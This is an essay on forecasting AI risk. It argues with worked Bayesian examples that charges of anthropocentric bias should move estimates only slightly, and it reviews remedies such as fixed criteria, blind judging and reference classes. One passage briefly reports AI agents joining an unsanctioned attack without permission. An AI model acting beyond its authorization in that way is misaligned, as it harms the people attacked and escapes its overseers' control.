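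Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) argues that anyone can find a bias to explain any position. For example, people might support a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose it because humans naturally prefer green forests. Alexander thinks it is fair to raise a bias publicly if this gives people surprising information, if someone has measured the bias, or if a less biased source is available.

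A charge of anthropocentric bias is weak by these standards. Readers already know that the forecaster is human, so the charge adds little new information. Researchers have not yet measured how far belief in human uniqueness shifts forecasts. There is also no obvious non-human source to consult instead, since even a language model might share the bias, having learned from human writing. The charge would be much stronger if researchers compared forecasts by strong and weak believers in human uniqueness and found a difference.

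Koçak and colleagues compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements that led to the others. About two thirds concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The study covers only the reasons people gave on one podcast, so it can't show their private motives. But evidence could change many of these disagreements, whatever their origin.

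### What bias does to an expert's testimony

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a bias should matter. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some capability is near, and you ask an expert. An unbiased expert would say "not near" 90% of the time if the capability were far off, and 20% of the time if it were near. The expert says "not near". Your estimate should fall to 18%:

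P(near) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

Now suppose the expert dislikes the idea of machines rivalling people, and so would say "not near" 60% of the time even if the capability were near. The same verdict should lower your estimate only to 40%:

P(near) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

The bias weakens the testimony but does not reverse it, because the expert is still more likely to say "not near" when it is true. If the expert said "not near" 90% of the time whether or not the capability was near, the verdict would carry no information and your estimate would stay at 50%. The verdict should raise your estimate above 50% only if the expert would say "not near" more often when the capability was near than when it was far off. A company hiding a product it was about to launch might do this, but pride alone would not normally cause it.

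An accuser seldom proves that an expert is biased. If you are unsure, you can estimate how often the expert would say "not near" when the capability is near by averaging the figures for a biased and an unbiased expert, weighted by the chance of each. If an unbiased expert would say it 20% of the time and a biased one 60%, a one in four chance of bias gives 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%.

| Chance that the expert is biased | Your estimate after hearing "not near" |
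|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 40% |

A weakly supported charge should therefore move the estimate by only a few percentage points. Even proof of this bias has a limited effect on the overall risk. If the capability would carry a 20% chance of serious harm, proof raises the overall chance of that harm from about 4% to 8%.

The same reasoning applies to an expert who is too ready to see danger. Suppose an unbiased expert says "near" 80% of the time when the capability is near and 10% of the time when it is far off. Hearing "near" should raise your estimate from 50% to 89%. If a wish to do important work raises the expert's 10% to 40%, hearing "near" should raise your estimate only to 67%. In both cases, discovering the bias moves you back towards your starting estimate, which is 50% here but could have been 5% or 95%.

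Asking more experts helps only if their errors are independent. If five experts with the first expert's bias all say "not near" and make their mistakes independently, your estimate should fall to about 12%. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and so would all be wrong together, their five verdicts provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 40%. A belief shared by a whole profession, or by most of humanity, could make experts wrong together in this way.

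All these percentages are invented, and they describe verdicts given without an argument. When an expert also gives an argument, a reader can check it, and the expert's bias doesn't make a sound argument any less sound. The bias may still have influenced which evidence the expert looked for, so the reader should also ask what the argument leaves out.

### A moderate view that does not depend on human uniqueness

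Some people expect slower change from AI without thinking that humans have any special ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster too.

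A hospital would need time to reorganise even if a machine were better than all its doctors, so the argument still holds if machines can do everything people can. It is no reason to lower the capability term, but it might justify lowering the harm term for the next few years, because institutions would have time to prepare.

This view is also comforting. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay that oliviahelens criticised. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. But the essay's appeal to readers is not evidence of how fast hospitals can change.

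A better objection is that some harms can happen without any institution's approval. Regulators have to approve a new drug before patients benefit, but an attacker doesn't need a company's permission to break into its network. The AI agents that joined July's unsanctioned attack acted without permission. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection. They expect capable models to remain widely available and want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. The two sides need evidence, rather than arguments about each other's motives, to settle whether defences can improve as fast as attacks.

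Another possible objection is that AI could automate AI research and then improve too fast for anyone to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are testing it. They report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers by leading AI agents.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, so the results could prove them wrong. This weakens the suspicion that "open-ended research" is just the latest ability to be declared human. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes unbiased beliefs, which are constrained by evidence, from biased beliefs, which people hold in spite of it. The charge of bias would be much more plausible if the agents' papers started to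 pass review and the group kept finding new reasons to discount them.

### What the research on remedies supports

A review in *AI and Ethics* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) covers 20 groups of biases that could affect decisions about AI, and possible remedies for them. It does not include anthropocentric bias, so applying its remedies to that bias involves some guesswork.

Telling people about a bias is often not enough to correct it. People who know about anchoring, the pull of the first number they hear, are still subject to it. In a financial experiment, a warning about following the herd made no difference. People who received explanations of overconfidence and feedback on their own mistakes became less overconfident, but their confidence still didn't match their accuracy. Telling people does sometimes help, as when a definition and an example reduced one family of errors among operations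 managers.

Changing what people do seems to work better. One method, "consider the opposite", has people list reasons why their first judgement might be wrong, and it reduced anchoring in an experiment. Incentives and discussion can also help. In a well-known problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a repeat of this experiment, 58% made the mistake. The figure was 33% when the researchers offered a small incentive, and 17% among people who could consult two others.

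A forecaster who is sure that machines will never match some human ability could use the first method by listing ways in which a machine might do so, and one who is sure that AI will kill everyone could list ways in which people might stay in control. A clever person can list reasons against any belief, even a well-supported one, so forecasters also need to judge how strong each reason is.

Developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, are trying to reach a particular conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends reviewers who lean the other way, because the two biases should at least partly cancel out. They will cancel completely only if they are equally strong. Discussion doesn't always bring opponents closer, either. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk met over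 several months and hardly converged.

Davies and Roy-Stang want researchers to test remedies inside organisations that make decisions about AI, because what works in a laboratory may not work for people with deadlines and competitors.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

People who decide whether a machine's success counts as intelligence only after seeing it can always find a reason why it doesn't. Writing down the criterion first makes this harder. The closest laboratory evidence concerns hindsight bias, people's tendency to think that they had expected an outcome all along. Participants in an experiment showed less of it when researchers gave them a list of their own earlier reasons. A written criterion could plausibly also stop people from changing their idea of intelligence, but sticking to a standard is a different task from remembering a prediction.

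The criterion should be narrow. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality mean. Two people could therefore predict "artificial general intelligence by 2035" and disagree in 2035 about whether it had arrived. They would have much less to argue about if they had instead predicted that a model would solve 30 of 40 unpublished mathematics problems in a day.

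This correction goes too far when people stick to a criterion that turns out to be bad. If the 40 problems had been in the model's training data, for example, a pass would mean little. Forecasters can deal with this by agreeing beforehand which discoveries would cancel a result. They should include grounds for cancelling a failure, such as faulty instructions, as well as grounds for cancelling a pass, such as leaked questions.

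### Hiding whether the work is human or machine

In Turing's game, the interrogator could not see which player was the machine. The experiments on art labels give good evidence for hiding the author, because people rated the same works lower when they believed that AI had made them. It is plausible that people who judge unlabelled work would also make better forecasts, but the experiments tested only how people judge finished work.

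People guess who made a work even when the author is hidden. In the online test that Chen and colleagues analysed, nobody told the respondents who had made each picture, but they tended to credit their favourites to humans.

Hiding the author's identity can remove information that a forecaster needs, since the same exam result can be weaker evidence of other abilities in a chatbot than in a medical student. A sensible procedure is to hide the author's identity during marking and reveal it before anyone draws conclusions about what else the author can do.

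### Replacing humans with another species

Large numbers and a wide range do not guarantee survival. Someone who argues "There are billions of us, spread over a huge area, so nothing could wipe us out" could have said the same of North America's passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. By the end of the century hardly any were left in the wild, mainly because people had hunted them and cut down their forests.

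The next step is to identify the advantages humans have over the pigeons, such as being able to notice that their numbers are falling and pass a law against hunting. Someone who ignores these advantages will overestimate the danger to humans. Once a forecaster has stated them, others can examine how much they would help. Noticing a decline is useful if the danger is slow, but much less useful if it kills within weeks.

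Changing the species affects people's answers. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, almost twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras rather than humans. But a changed answer isn't necessarily better. The students who drew concept maps also changed their ratings, and some may have become less accurate. Substituting another species is a plausible way to find a hidden assumption, but there is little reason to trust a probability produced this way.

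### Estimating the three parts separately

Estimating capability, harm and severity separately prevents opposite errors from hiding each other and shows where two people disagree. Davies and Roy-Stang similarly recommend dividing projects into smaller tasks, which reduces people's tendency to underestimate how long the work will take. But task times are added together, while the parts of a risk estimate are multiplied, so the evidence from project planning does not transfer directly.

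When forecasters estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, using too many steps can make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose one forecaster divides the path to a capability into three steps, gives each a probability of 80%, and gets 51%. Another, without any new evidence, divides the same path into six steps, also gives each 80%, and gets 26%. To be consistent with the first estimate, the second forecaster should have given each step about 89%, but people who think about one small step at a time may not notice this.

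In *The newsletter at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2024 essay of theirs that makes a more basic objection, that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They are right that multiplying guesses gives another guess, and using ranges makes this obvious. If the probability of capability is between 40% and 80%, and the probability of harm given capability is between 1% and 30%, the probability of harm is between 0.4% and 24%. A government can't decide exactly what to do from a range that wide. But the range does show that most of the uncertainty is about harm given capability, where the highest figure is 30 times the lowest, and that further research on capability alone would not narrow it much.

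### Comparing AI with past technologies

Forecasters who suspect that they are treating humans or their own time as special can start from what happened in similar cases, which planners call reference class forecasting. Davies and Roy-Stang describe three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, collecting at least five results, and basing the estimate on their distribution, for example by taking the median. Suppose five earlier technologies took 10, 15, 25, 30 and 40 years to change how most firms worked. The median would be 25 years, and a forecaster who expected AI to do it in three years would need to explain why AI is different.

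Davies and Roy-Stang recommend the method for estimating how long projects will take. Applying it to a whole technology is more speculative, because the answer depends heavily on the class chosen for comparison. A comparison with electricity suggests that AI will take decades to transform the economy. But ChatGPT reached 100 million regular users within two months, which nobody could have predicted from the spread of electricity. Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably reply that their argument is about companies, and that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company.

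Relying on the past can also lead to normalcy bias, the tendency to expect events to go as usual despite signs of danger. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so estimating the risk by counting past cases will always give zero. Yet if each of 20 major inventions had carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance that none caused one would still be 36%. Davies and Roy-Stang also warn that the most advanced AI systems may have far more impact than typical ones, so even a representative sample could mislead.

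Rejecting every comparison would also overcorrect, because the forecaster would have no record to check an estimate against. A forecaster can choose several reference classes before working out what each implies, and then report all the results. If comparisons with electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons lead to very different estimates, the final estimate should reflect that disagreement.
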